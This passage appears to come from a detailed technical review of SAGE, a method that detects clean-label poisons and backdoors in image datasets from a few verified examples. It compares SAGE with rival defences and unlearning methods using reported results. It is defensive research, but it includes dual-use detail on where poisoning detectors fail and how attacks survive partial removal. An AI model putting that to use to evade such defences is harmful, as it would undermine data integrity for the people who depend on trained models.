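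Two studies of models trained on pairs of images and text are somewhat closer to SAGE's problem, because they look for traces other than a wrong label. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They found that backdoor poisons have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean examples in CLIP's learned features, and that traditional local outlier detectors find them easily. With four graphics cards, the method can clean a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes. But it looks for isolated examples, whereas SAGE needs the poisons to be near each other. A loose group of poisons some distance from the clean data could meet both conditions.

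*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed pretrained encoders to extract features from images and text. It measures, among other things, whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and whether the same phrases recur. Over 19 attack configurations, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples, without any verified poisons or verified clean examples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, those averages would mean a precision of about 16%. Much of its evidence comes from the text, and CIFAR-10 has no text beyond the class names.

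Secrecy is a reason for the defender to train their own extractor, even if a public model detects today's poisons just as well. An attacker can download DINOv2 and design poisons whose features look ordinary, but can't do this directly with an extractor that the defender keeps private.

Running the same rule with DINOv2, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and SAGE's extractor would show whether the special training matters. This comparison would take little work, because Han and colleagues already have the poisoned datasets and the trusted sets, and each detection pass with their own extractor takes four minutes. Each extractor would need its own τ, because the typical similarity between two images differs from one feature space to another.

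## How well does detection from 22 trusted examples work?

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks, three triggerless and four backdoor. Against the triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, it found nearly every poison. On Tiny ImageNet it found only half, and the backdoors still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered images after SAGE cleaned the data.

### Triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10

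The triggerless attacks were feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. Han and colleagues ran each one at pixel budgets of 8, 16 and 22, with 20 trials per budget. Every trial had its own base, target and 500 poisons. For feature collision and bullseye polytope, the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had. For gradient matching, the victim trained a network from scratch, and the attacker knew only its architecture and training procedure.

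The first two columns of results cover all nine settings, and the others cover the three budgets for the attacks named.

| Defence | Poisons found | Images removed | Success, feature collision | Success, bullseye polytope | Success, gradient matching | Accuracy, first two attacks | Accuracy, gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15–35% | 95–100% | 75–100% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
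| SAGE | 96–100% | 769–995 | 0% | 0% | 0–5% | 92.6–94.3% | 89.8–90.3% |
| Deep k-NN | 4–44% | 205–406 | 0–10% | 0–20% | 5–10% | 93.9–94.8% | 89.7–90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 5–21% | 1,000 | 15–35% | 25–40% | 20–60% | 91.6–92.6% | 88.4–89.5% |
| EPIC | 11–96% | 9,190–20,174 | 0% | 0–15% | 5–10% | 94.6–94.7% | 87.9–88.1% |
| Confusion Training | not reported | not reported | 5–20% | 25–70% | 10–15% | 93.3–95.0% | 90.4–91.2% |

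SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting, and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data. Between 49% and 65% of the images it removed were poisons. In the bullseye polytope trials at ε = 8 it found all 500 every time. (That count must include the two poisons the defender started with, since SAGE scores only the other images.)

SAGE's recall on gradient matching is the most impressive result, since Deep k-NN and EPIC each found at most 60 of these poisons. SAGE can detect poisons that are far from the target as long as they resemble each other in its own feature space, as these apparently do.

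The bullseye polytope attack gives the clearest evidence that removing the poisons stops the attack. It worked in 59 of 60 trials without a defence and in none of 60 after SAGE. The true success rate after SAGE, pooled across the three budgets, is probably below 5%. Feature collision worked in only 15 of 60 trials without a defence, so there was less for a defence to prevent, and EPIC also stopped it every time.

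The number of clean images lost is less certain. At ε = 8, it ranges from 347 to 506 in the main results, depending on the attack, but from 180 to 220 in another experiment that appears to use the same setting. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### What went wrong with gradient matching?

SAGE found the gradient-matching poisons, but it's hard to tell how much that helped. Accuracy fell under every defence, from 94.9% to between 87.9% and 91.2%. It fell even with Deep k-NN, which removed very little data, so the removals alone probably didn't cause the drop.

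The drop looks even stranger next to the backdoor experiments, where the victim trained the same kind of network from scratch and cleaning with SAGE lowered accuracy by at most half a point on three of the four attacks. Han and colleagues state that they used a single training recipe for all the backdoor models. They don't say this about gradient matching, so a change of recipe between the undefended and defended models may have lowered both accuracy and attack success.

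The attack success rates partly fit this suspicion. Deep k-NN left at least 440 of the 500 poisons in the data on average, yet the attack worked in only 5 of 60 trials. SAGE left 20 or fewer, and the attack worked in at most 3 of 60. Sixty trials are too few to distinguish these two rates. But Meta-Sift removed about as many poisons as Deep k-NN, and the attack worked in 24 of its 60 trials, so a shared change of recipe can't be the whole explanation.

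We don't know how much of the fall in attack success from 90% to 5% or less is due to SAGE. Measuring attack success after removing 850 random images and training with the same recipe as the defended models would help answer this. This uncertainty doesn't affect the recall figures, because SAGE scores the images before the victim trains anything.

### Backdoors

Each backdoor attack poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the base class in CIFAR-10. One was Narcissus, and the other three were versions of Wicked Oddities with different triggers: a small patch (BadNets), a faint overlay (Blended) and a wave pattern (SIG). The table gives the average attack success rate over 10 runs, with the model's accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

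| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% (95.2%) | 90% (94.7%) | 94% (94.7%) | 94% (94.5%) |
| SAGE | 13% (92.8%) | 27% (94.9%) | 46% (94.7%) | 34% (94.0%) |
| Activation clustering | 4% (90.2%) | 89% (94.7%) | 94% (94.5%) | 94% (94.1%) |
| SPECTRE | 12% (90.5%) | 90% (94.3%) | 56% (94.3%) | 76% (94.0%) |
| Confusion Training | 10% (91.5%) | 81% (94.8%) | 57% (94.1%) | 76% (94.5%) |
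| FLARE | 5% (53.6%) | 7% (55.1%) | 10% (45.9%) | 7% (49.4%) |

On the three Wicked attacks, SAGE did better than every other defence that left a usable model. FLARE got lower attack success rates but left the classifier unusable.

Against Narcissus, however, three other defences beat SAGE, though their accuracy was one to three points lower. Han and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that only one baseline got significantly lower attack success than SAGE, and that its accuracy fell below 50%. Activation clustering held Narcissus to 4% attack success with an accuracy of 90%, and FLARE's accuracy was above 50% on two of the four attacks.

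A success rate of 27% to 46% also leaves the attacker with a useful backdoor. An attacker who can submit three different triggered images has a 61% to 84% chance that at least one works, if the outcomes are independent. A triggerless attacker has only one target, so they don't get these extra chances.

Han and colleagues don't report how many backdoor poisons SAGE found or how many clean images it removed, and these counts could change the interpretation of the Narcissus result. Accuracy over all ten classes fell by 2.4 points. If the whole loss came from the base class, accuracy on that class fell by 24 points. SAGE would then have discarded many clean images of that class. A model trained on few images of a class is less likely to assign that label to any image, with or without the trigger, so this could explain part of the fall in attack success.

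Accuracy barely changed on the Wicked attacks, so their remaining success presumably comes from poisons that SAGE missed. Wicked Oddities picks images that are far from the rest of their class. These images may also be far from each other, so two examples may represent them poorly.

### The poisons or the method?

SAGE scores images by a new method and also receives two verified poisons, while the baselines receive none. Most baselines had no trusted examples, and Confusion Training had only clean ones. Han and colleagues conclude that knowing a few poisons is disproportionately valuable. That may well be true, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the poisons from that of the scoring method.

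The labels of the two poisons alone would have helped some of the baselines by limiting the search to the base class, such as frogs. Against bullseye polytope at ε = 8, for example, EPIC removed 9,242 images to catch 448 poisons. If its clean removals were spread evenly over the data, only about 800 of them were frogs, so EPIC restricted to frogs would have removed about 1,250 images and caught just as many poisons. SAGE would still be ahead, catching all 500 poisons with 847 images removed, but the difference in discarded data would be much smaller than the published one.

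Knowing the base class can't alone explain SAGE's higher recall on gradient-matching poisons. Deep k-NN and EPIC missed nearly 90% or more of these poisons, and restricting those two methods to the base class wouldn't find any of the ones they missed.

Testing simpler detectors on the same features would help show what accounts for SAGE's results. Using the same 22 trusted examples, one detector could fit a heavily regularised linear classifier, and another could flag an image whenever its most similar trusted example is a poison. If these also found 480 poisons, little of SAGE's success would be due to its weighted average. A third detector could use only the 20 clean images, for example by flagging images that resemble none of them. SAGE itself can't work with only clean examples, because every image would score zero. The paper reports none of these tests.

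SCR is an obvious alternative to SAGE because it needs about 300 clean CIFAR-10 images and no poisons, but nobody has compared the two directly. The two papers use different clean-label backdoors. Both include Confusion Training, but its results are a poor basis for an indirect comparison. In SCR's tests, it found over 90% of the poisons from each clean-label attack, while in SAGE's tests, the three Wicked attacks still succeeded 57% to 81% of the time after it was used. Either the attacks were much harder or Confusion Training had less clean data to work with, and Han and colleagues don't say how much they gave it.

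As of early October 2026, SAGE appears to have no public code, independent replication or later comparison, which is unsurprising because the paper was published that month.

### Is half of the poisons enough?

On Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues tested only the bullseye polytope attack, with ε = 8, 250 poisons, and 20 trials. The victim trained a VGG-16 network from scratch. Bullseye polytope is designed for transfer learning, and it succeeded in only 6 of the 20 trials without a defense.

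| Defence | Poisons found, of 250 | Images removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30% | 61.5% |
| SAGE | 126 | 187 | 10% | 61.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 78 | 220 | 20% | 55.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 58.7% |
| EPIC | 87 | 40,036 | 30% | 55.7% |
| Confusion Training | not reported | not reported | 25% | 60.3% |

Two-thirds of the images SAGE removed were poisons, the highest precision of any defence here. Its recall was only 50% and varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 39 poisons. The trusted set may be partly responsible. Han and colleagues give its size only for CIFAR-10, but if they again used two poisons plus two clean images from each class, it had 402 examples. A set that large would take far more work to verify than one of 22, and would make SAGE's criterion for a poison much stricter.

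Han and colleagues infer from the lower success rate that the attack works only if a large enough share of its poisons survives. The evidence is thin, since the attack worked in 2 trials with SAGE and 6 without it. If the trials were independent and SAGE had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Meta-Sift found 3 of the 250 poisons, and the number of successful trials rose from 6 to 10.

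The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a defense's success depends on more than the number of poisons it removes. Against bullseye polytope at ε = 16, Deep k-NN found 176 of the 500 poisons and the attack failed every time. EPIC found 481, but the attack worked in 3 of 20 trials. EPIC drops images during training, so a poison can influence the model before EPIC removes it. Deep k-NN may also have removed the most effective poisons. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a classifier of dogs and fish used a single poison and never failed, so a detector that missed that poison would have been no better than none.

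### What happens when some poisons remain

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question for models that are already in use. In its setting, a developer learns after training a model that some of the data was manipulated, but can identify only part of it. The task is to remove the effect of all the manipulated data, including the part the developer hasn't found.

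Deleting the known poisons and retraining can fail if some poisons remain unidentified. Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 1% of the images with BadNets, a patch attack that changes labels. They treated a random 10% of the 500 poisons as identified, then 20%, and so on. Retraining brought no improvement when less than 80% were identified, even close to that threshold, where only about 100 poisons remained among 50,000 images. It worked when every poison was identified. They found the same pattern on a set of medical scans.

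Some kinds of bad data behave differently. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining helped more with each extra batch of mislabelled images they removed.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to how much the corrupted examples have in common. A network can learn from a few examples that a white patch means "airplane", and then applies that rule to every image with the patch. The poisons a detector misses are enough to teach the rule again. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so each one that remains mainly harms the network's prediction for that one example.

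Clean-label backdoors share a trigger, so they could still work if a detector misses a few poisons. Narcissus has worked with 0.05% of a training set poisoned. If that share is also enough on CIFAR-10, where it is 25 images, a detector facing 500 poisons would need a recall above 95% to stop the attack. SAGE reaches that on the triggerless attacks, but nobody has reported whether it does on the backdoors. A recall of 50%, as on Tiny ImageNet, would probably not stop Narcissus.

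The effect of removing only some of the poisons is harder to predict for triggerless attacks. Each poison has its own perturbation, so there is no visible pattern to relearn, but they all push the model toward the same mistake on the same target. Success probably depends on their combined push, so the attack should weaken gradually as poisons are removed instead of staying at full strength after half are gone. Neither unlearning paper tested this. A direct test would remove a random 10%, 20% and so on of the gradient-matching poisons, retrain each time with the same recipe and plot the success rate. The plot would also show what recall a detector needs.

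### Repairing the model instead of the data

If the detector can't find enough poisons, the defender could try to change the model so that the missed ones lose their effect. Goel and colleagues had some success with selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisons than to the rest of the data. Identifying 10% of the BadNets poisons was enough to remove the backdoor, because the link between the patch and the wrong label depended mostly on a few weights. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about nine points on average, and the method didn't help with the swapped cats and dogs, whose effect was spread over many weights.

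Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved on SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. REM takes another route:

1. It adds spare neurons to the network.
2. It makes the original neurons forget the known poisons, which also damages their ordinary performance.
3. It trains on all the data again to repair this damage, and sends the known poisons through one fixed group of the spare neurons. Other poisons should have their effect stored in the spare neurons too.
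4. It deletes the spare neurons.

A small network treated with REM gave 81% of the corrupted images their correct labels, averaged over three kinds of corruption and discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Retraining without the known corrupted images gave 54%. Accuracy on clean test images was about 90.5% for both. The share of corrupted images labeled correctly wouldn't mean much for clean-label poisons, because their labels are already correct. You would have to check how the network classifies the attack's target instead.

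Two newer methods need even less. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) claim that their method works with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. It saves the gradient on the full dataset at the end of training, compares it with the gradient on the data to be kept, and uses the difference to choose which weights to reset before a final round of training. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) present a method that doesn't need the training data. It uses a small set of examples with the same type of corruption to find a direction in which to shift the model's weights, and they report that this nearly eliminates backdoor triggers. A defender with a few verified poisons might use them this way without first finding the others, although two examples may be too few.

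Most of this success is on backdoors that change labels, and there's reason to doubt that it carries over to clean-label poisoning. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave the methods every poisoned example, which made the task easier than any above, but no method could undo all the attacks they tested, which included gradient matching. They conclude that such methods currently offer little advantage over retraining from scratch.

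For someone using SAGE, then, the sensible choice is to delete the flagged images and retrain. Another reason to retrain is that about 40% of the images SAGE flags are clean. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li et al., 2024) found that SSD and a similar method lost a lot of accuracy when the set to be forgotten contained many clean images, while retraining still worked well.

Li and colleagues' own method traces poisons from one misclassified input, as Poison Forensics and GAS do. It estimates how strongly each training image influenced the error, then gives the input a random label, blurs or rotates it, and estimates the influence again. A poison's influence drops nearly every time, while a clean image's influence changes little or in no consistent direction. In tests that included gradient matching with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, they report that deleting the images it found and retraining removed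 the attack more reliably than the rival detectors did. A defender who knows the target can therefore use this method to find poisons that SAGE missed.

Goel and colleagues also considered using the known poisons to find the rest, as SAGE does, but doubted that it would work. Results in learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the known set is small, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. They were considering 500 known poisons in a dataset where each image consisted of 3,072 numbers. SAGE works with two known poisons, probably because it learns from a separate dataset how to compare images.

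### Inspecting what the detector flags

The expert could also use SAGE's output to choose which images to inspect next. Against gradient matching at ε = 16, SAGE flagged 897 images, of which 480 were poisons. An expert who examines 20 of them at random should find about 11 poisons and 9 clean images. In the full dataset, where 1 image in 100 is a poison, finding 11 would take 1,100 inspections on average.

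Ordinary annotators would gain much less from this. At the error rates in the study by Zeng and colleagues, 64% of the images they picked from SAGE's list would be poisons, compared with 1.5% if they inspected the full dataset. But 54% of the images on the list are already poisons, so nearly all of that improvement comes from SAGE.

Inspecting the whole list for clean images is hardly worth the effort, since it would take almost 900 careful inspections to recover about 420 of them, or 0.8% of the training set.

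The better use is to enlarge the trusted set and run SAGE again, which Han and colleagues didn't try. However, the balance of poisons and clean images in the set affects every score. If the expert adds only the 11 new poisons, the trusted set will have 13 poisoned frogs and 2 clean ones, and a clean frog equally similar to all 15 will get a score of up to 0.87. SAGE would then discard a large part of the frog class. If the 9 clean images are also frogs and are added too, the score falls to about 0.54, still just above the threshold. To bring it below the threshold, the expert would have to verify a few more clean frogs, or the program could give each group a fixed total weight regardless of its size.

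The 9 clean images are also useful because SAGE misclassified them. They show where clean images lie close to the poisons, and other clean images near them would get lower scores in the second round.

SAGE has already found at least 96% of the triggerless poisons on CIFAR-10, so its recall there can't improve much. Recall could improve more on Tiny ImageNet, where SAGE missed 124 poisons. But using more examples from the images it flagged may not help find them, because SAGE flagged those images for resembling the two poisons it already had.

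The base class is a better place to look for the remaining poisons. It has about 500 images, 250 of them poisoned. After SAGE removes 187 images, between 313 and 374 remain in the class, depending on how many of the clean images it removed were from that class, and 124 of these are poisons. An expert who inspects them at random will find a poison in about every third image. On CIFAR-10, the same search would take around 200 inspections per poison, because SAGE would have left about 20 poisons among more than 4,000 frog images.

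## Why does it matter which classes the trusted set covers?

SAGE's default trusted set has two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Verifying 20 clean images chosen at random would take as much work, but such a set usually leaves out at least one class. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that random sets led SAGE to discard many more clean images.

### Balanced and random sets

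They used feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, all at ε = 8, and gradually increased the number of verified poisons.

| Clean examples | Verified poisons needed to find most of the rest | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced across classes | 2 | 180–220 |
| Random | about 5 | 1,500–2,200 |

If SAGE finds 480 poisons either way, its precision is about 70% with a balanced set and about 20% with a random one.

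SAGE lost fewer clean images with balanced trusted sets than the 272 to 506 it lost in the main results. Random sets raised the loss to about three times the 506 maximum, so balanced sets still have a clear advantage.

The paper also claims that the distribution of the clean examples across classes matters more than their number. The evidence for this is weaker, because the experiment as described varies how the clean examples are chosen and the number of poisons, but not the number of clean examples. The description also omits how many clean images the random sets contained. A worked example gives the claim some support.

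### What happens to an airplane

The weights in SAGE's score always add up to 1, even if nothing in the trusted set resembles the image.

Suppose that frog is the base class, τ is 13.05, and SAGE is scoring a clean picture of an airplane.

| Trusted images | Similarity to the airplane | Weight of each, before dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clean airplanes | 0.6 | 2,515 |
| 18 other clean images | 0.1 | 3.7 |
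| 2 poisoned frogs | 0.3 | 50 |

The score is 100 / (100 + 5,030 + 66), or 0.02, and SAGE keeps the picture. If we replace the two trusted airplanes with two more images at similarity 0.1, the score becomes 100 / (100 + 74), or 0.58, and SAGE discards the picture. The picture is as close to the poisons as before, but the trusted set no longer contains an image that is closer to it than the poisons are.

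This could plausibly affect the airplane class. If the attacker altered the frog images to be close to a certain airplane in one extractor's feature space, they may also be slightly closer to airplanes in another's.

A single trusted airplane image would bring this picture's score down to 0.04. Without one, the defender would need 28 unrelated clean images to bring the score below 0.5. The number of examples matters, but an example from the right class helps far more than one from another class.

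At τ = 3.53, the other value in the paper, the score would rise only from 0.12 to 0.17, and SAGE would keep the picture either way. The heavy losses with random sets are easier to explain at τ = 13.05, though the similarities in this example are invented.

### Why a missing base class is the worst case

The verified poisons are frogs, so a clean frog resembles them much more than an airplane does. Suppose a clean frog's similarity is 0.8 to the trusted clean frogs, 0.7 to the poisons and 0.1 to everything else. With two clean frogs in the trusted set, it scores 0.21. Without them, the poisons are the only frogs to compare it with, and it scores above 0.99.

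More clean images from other classes won't fix this. It would take over 5,000 of them to bring the frog's score below 0.5, compared with 28 for the airplane. The same is true of nearly every clean frog, so SAGE could discard most of the 4,500 clean frogs in the dataset.

A missing class doesn't cause an obvious failure, because SAGE's labels at detection are "clean" and "poisoned", and both are always present. The program still gives every frog a score, and the score doesn't show that the comparison was unfair.

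One possible safeguard is to remove an image only if it is very similar to a verified poison. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.5 would keep the airplane but still remove the frog.

### The odds with random draws

If each of ten classes is equally common, the chance that 20 random images miss a particular class is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The chance that they cover all ten is

Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(10, j) (1 − j/10)²⁰ ≈ 0.21

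where j runs from 0 to 10, and C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j classes out of ten. The alternating signs correct for counting sets that miss several classes more than once. So about four random sets in five miss at least one class, and the average set misses 1.2.

The odds are slightly worse for the base class. A tenth of the frogs are poisoned, so only one clean image in 11 is a frog. The number of clean frogs among 20 random clean images varies a lot:

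| Clean frogs in the trusted set | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 or more | 27% |

If SAGE lost all 4,500 clean frog images whenever the trusted set lacked the base class, the average number of lost images would rise by about 670. Han and colleagues observed an increase of roughly 1,300 to 2,000. If their random sets had 20 clean images, the missing base class can explain at most about half of the increase. The rest presumably comes from sets that lacked other classes or had only one clean frog image.

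The last row of the table may explain why random sets needed more verified poisons. With six clean frogs and two poisoned ones, a poisoned frog must be noticeably more similar to the poisons before SAGE flags it. Five verified poisons would nearly balance the six clean frogs. Han and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

A defender can avoid these odds without verifying any more images. The labels in a clean-label attack are correct, so a program can use them to pick images from each class for the expert to check.

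A defender who finds two poisons by random inspection at a poisoning rate of 1% will already have enough clean images. The search takes about 200 inspections, and the roughly 198 clean images it yields almost certainly cover all ten classes. It's better to use only a few per class. Using all 198 would include about 18 frogs, and a poisoned frog would then have to be 0.17 more similar to the two verified poisons than to the clean frogs. A defender who found the poisons by tracing, or by searching only among frogs, would still have to verify clean images from the other classes.

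### Coverage while training the extractor

The paper's other evidence on coverage concerns the reference set used to train the feature extractor on CIFAR-100. Han and colleagues tried four sizes.

| Reference images | Average per class | Learned τ | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 51.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.29 | 63.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 3.53 | 73.5% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.02 | 68.7% |

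With 22 references, most queries had no reference from their own class. Weighting near references more heavily then mostly favoured wrong answers, so training pushed τ towards zero, where all references count equally. Han and colleagues conclude that class coverage matters as well as the size of the reference set.

The table only partly supports this. One hundred references are enough to cover every class, but accuracy was almost ten points higher with 200, so the number per class matters too. The table also can't show what happens when classes are missing at detection time. A set of 22 references covers at most 22 of the 100 classes, so it could give the right answer for at most 22% of the test images. The reported 51.7% must come from a test with a fuller reference set.

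### Classes with very few examples

A class can still do badly when the trusted set has only one example of it. In *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance*, Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2021) tested ten methods that learn to recognise new classes of photographs from a few examples. One was Matching Networks, whose weighted average is the model for the one in SAGE. In one test, the five classes had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 examples.

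| Examples of the class | Share of its images that Matching Networks recognised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 7 | 73% |
| 9 | 84% |

Matching Networks still handled the imbalance better than most methods. Their overall accuracy fell from 62.3% with five examples per class to 57.3% when each class had a random number from one to nine. The accuracy of a network fine-tuned on the same examples fell from 62.7% to 49.7%. Ochal and colleagues suggest that Matching Networks are more robust because they process each example individually.

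For SAGE, the important comparison is between clean and poisoned frogs. If a defender has one clean frog and five verified poisons, clean frogs are at the same kind of disadvantage as the class with one example. One trusted airplane was enough for the earlier airplane because the poisons were much less similar to it, but clean frogs don't have that gap in similarity.

Two clean frogs to five poisons is also an unbalanced ratio, but SAGE seems to tolerate it. If the range of 180 to 220 lost images in the balanced experiment covers the runs with five poisons, then at τ = 13.05 most clean frogs must be at least 0.07 more similar to the trusted clean frogs than to the poisons. This would be indirect evidence that the extractor separates clean frogs from poisons.

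### When the dataset itself is unbalanced

Deep k-NN has no trusted set, but the number of images in each class affects its vote in a similar way. Peri and colleagues tested this with a convex polytope attack in which five poisoned ship images surrounded a target frog image. Each class had 50 images, including the poisons, and k was 100. They then removed some of the frog images.

With 50 frogs, a poisoned ship surrounded by frogs can have up to 50 frogs among its neighbours. There are only 49 other ships, so "frog" can win the vote. With 25 frogs, the remaining 75 neighbours must come from other classes. If more than 25 of them are ships, "ship" can win the vote, and the poison stays in the data. In the experiment, the defence failed more often with fewer than about 35 frogs.

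They fixed this by duplicating the frog images until there were as many as in each of the other classes. Two copies of 25 frogs, for example, give 50 votes again. The defence then worked almost every time, however few distinct frogs there were, and the trained model's accuracy on ordinary test images rose by as much as 8%.

Duplicating trusted examples would have a similar effect in SAGE. Two copies of the only clean frog image would count as much as two poisons, but would represent the variety of clean frogs no better than one copy. When Ochal and colleagues duplicated examples from the smaller classes, the accuracy of Matching Networks rose only from 57.3% to 58.2%. Duplication can't help a class with no examples, because there is nothing to copy.

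Other detectors also get worse on unbalanced data. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on handwritten digits, with nine small classes and one large one. The attack was BadNets, which changes labels, so the results may not apply to clean-label poisons. When the large class was twice the size of each small one, activation clustering found 62% of the poisons. At 100 times the size it found 32%, and at 200 times it found almost none. SCALE-UP, another of the three, still found every poison at 100 times, but it also flagged 84% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues explain that the large class dominates statistics calculated over the whole dataset, while the small classes have too little data for reliable estimates.

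The features can also make rare classes hard to distinguish from outliers. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues try to detect images that belong to none of the training classes. They report that models often confuse these outliers with ordinary images of rare classes, which leads to many false positives. When a network was trained from scratch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, its features for rare classes and outliers overlapped heavily. The overlap was smaller in a network pretrained on a large separate dataset.

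SAGE may avoid this second problem because its extractor learns from CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size. Rare classes would still need their own trusted examples, and random draws would miss them more often than common ones. No test of SAGE has used an unbalanced dataset.

### How the trusted set grows

Two clean images per class add up to only 20 for CIFAR-10, but the total grows in proportion to the number of classes. Drawing images at random takes even more to get two from every class. The last column assumes that all classes are equally common.

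| Classes | Clean images at two per class | Random clean images for a 95% chance of covering every class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | about 50 |
| 100 | 200 | about 750 |
| 200 | 400 | about 1,650 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 9,900 |

SCR's clean set also grows with the number of classes, at 30 images per class, so SAGE's is always one-fifteenth the size. But 2,000 careful inspections are many more than the "few dozen" that Han and colleagues argue experts can practically verify.

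The size of SAGE's trusted set for Tiny ImageNet isn't reported. If the set followed the paper's problem statement, which assumes the same number of clean examples from every class, it must have had at least 200 clean images, one for each class. The results are consistent with good class coverage, since SAGE lost only about 61 clean images.

Like SAGE, the anomaly detection method in *One-to-Normal* (2025) needs examples from every class. It compares images with a few normal ones, and the paper lists the need for several reference images from each category as a limitation.

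The trusted set may not need to grow with the number of classes if the attacker uses only one base class and the defender ignores flags on images outside it. If the base class is frogs, the defender ignores any flags on airplanes, so the trusted set needs only clean frogs and poisoned frogs. Two of each would make four images, whether the dataset has ten classes or 1,000. Nobody has tested this version, and it would miss poisons in any other class.

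### Which images within a class?

Images within a class also vary, so two trusted frog images may not represent the rest. *ResAD* (2024), which describes another anomaly detector that uses a few normal references, acknowledges that randomly chosen references may not represent a class whose images differ widely. It recommends using more references and choosing them evenly from clusters of similar images.

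Wang and Sabuncu measured how much the choice of reference image matters when each class has only one. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the error rate was 45.3% with randomly chosen images and 39.0% with the image nearest the centre of each class in feature space. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are easier to tell apart, the error rate fell only from 28.4% to 27.8%. Since clean and poisoned frogs are at least as hard to tell apart as dog breeds, SAGE might benefit from choosing its trusted examples carefully.

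The defender could have the extractor pick central images for the expert to verify, but a central frog may not resemble the clean frogs most at risk, which are those near the poisons. If the expert can inspect only a few images, one central frog and one clean frog from near the verified poisons might be better than two central frogs.

### Coverage of the poisons

The verified poisons also need to represent the poisons that SAGE is meant to detect. In the experiments, they all came from the base class and from the same attack as the other poisons. This is realistic when there is one attack with one base class, but the attack's poisons may still differ. If they form two separate groups in feature space and both verified poisons belong to one group, SAGE may miss the other.

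Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a comparable problem in anomaly detection. In *Beyond Normal References*, the detector has a few normal images and a few anomalous ones, such as photographs of defective products. They argue that a few anomalies can't represent every type, and that matching new images directly to them biases the detector towards the types they include. To illustrate this, they deliberately chose an anomalous reference unlike the defect in the test image, and direct matching highlighted the wrong parts of the image.

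Their method, IDEAL, compares differences from normal images instead:

1. It finds the most similar normal reference for each patch of an anomalous image and subtracts its features.
2. It reduces the part of the difference that ordinary variation among similar normal patches can explain.
3. It learns a small set of directions that describe the remaining differences.
4. It subtracts normal references from a new image in the same way, and measures how much of the difference lies along those directions.

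A defect can then score highly without resembling any known defect, as long as it differs from normal images in a similar direction. Wang and colleagues report that this works for unseen types of anomaly on eight real-world datasets.

A version for poisons would subtract a similar clean frog from a poisoned one, leaving mostly the effect of the attacker's changes. Two poisons that start from very different frogs might then look alike. But IDEAL learns to find these directions from a separate dataset of labelled normal and anomalous images. The defender would have to make such a dataset by running known attacks on clean images, and the directions might not suit a new attack.

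*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) has a "hard setting" in which all the known anomalies come from one class and the test contains only other anomaly classes. A similar experiment would be informative for SAGE. It could group the poisons of one attack by their positions in SAGE's feature space, draw both verified poisons from one group, and measure recall on the other groups. Wicked Oddities would be a good attack to start with because its poisons may differ widely.

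## When would these detectors fail?

Han and colleagues tested SAGE under conditions that a real defender can't count on. Every trusted example had the correct verdict, the verified poisons came from the only attack in the data, no attacker tried to evade SAGE, and the images were small photographs of everyday things.

### Errors in the trusted set

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a set of clean examples, first with a pure set and then with some bad examples mixed in. The last column gives the result of guessing at random or using no defence.

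| Defence | Bad examples in the clean set | What the test measured | Pure set | Set with errors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC for recognising backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
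| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

With a single poison among its 100 images, the frequency detector did far worse than guessing.

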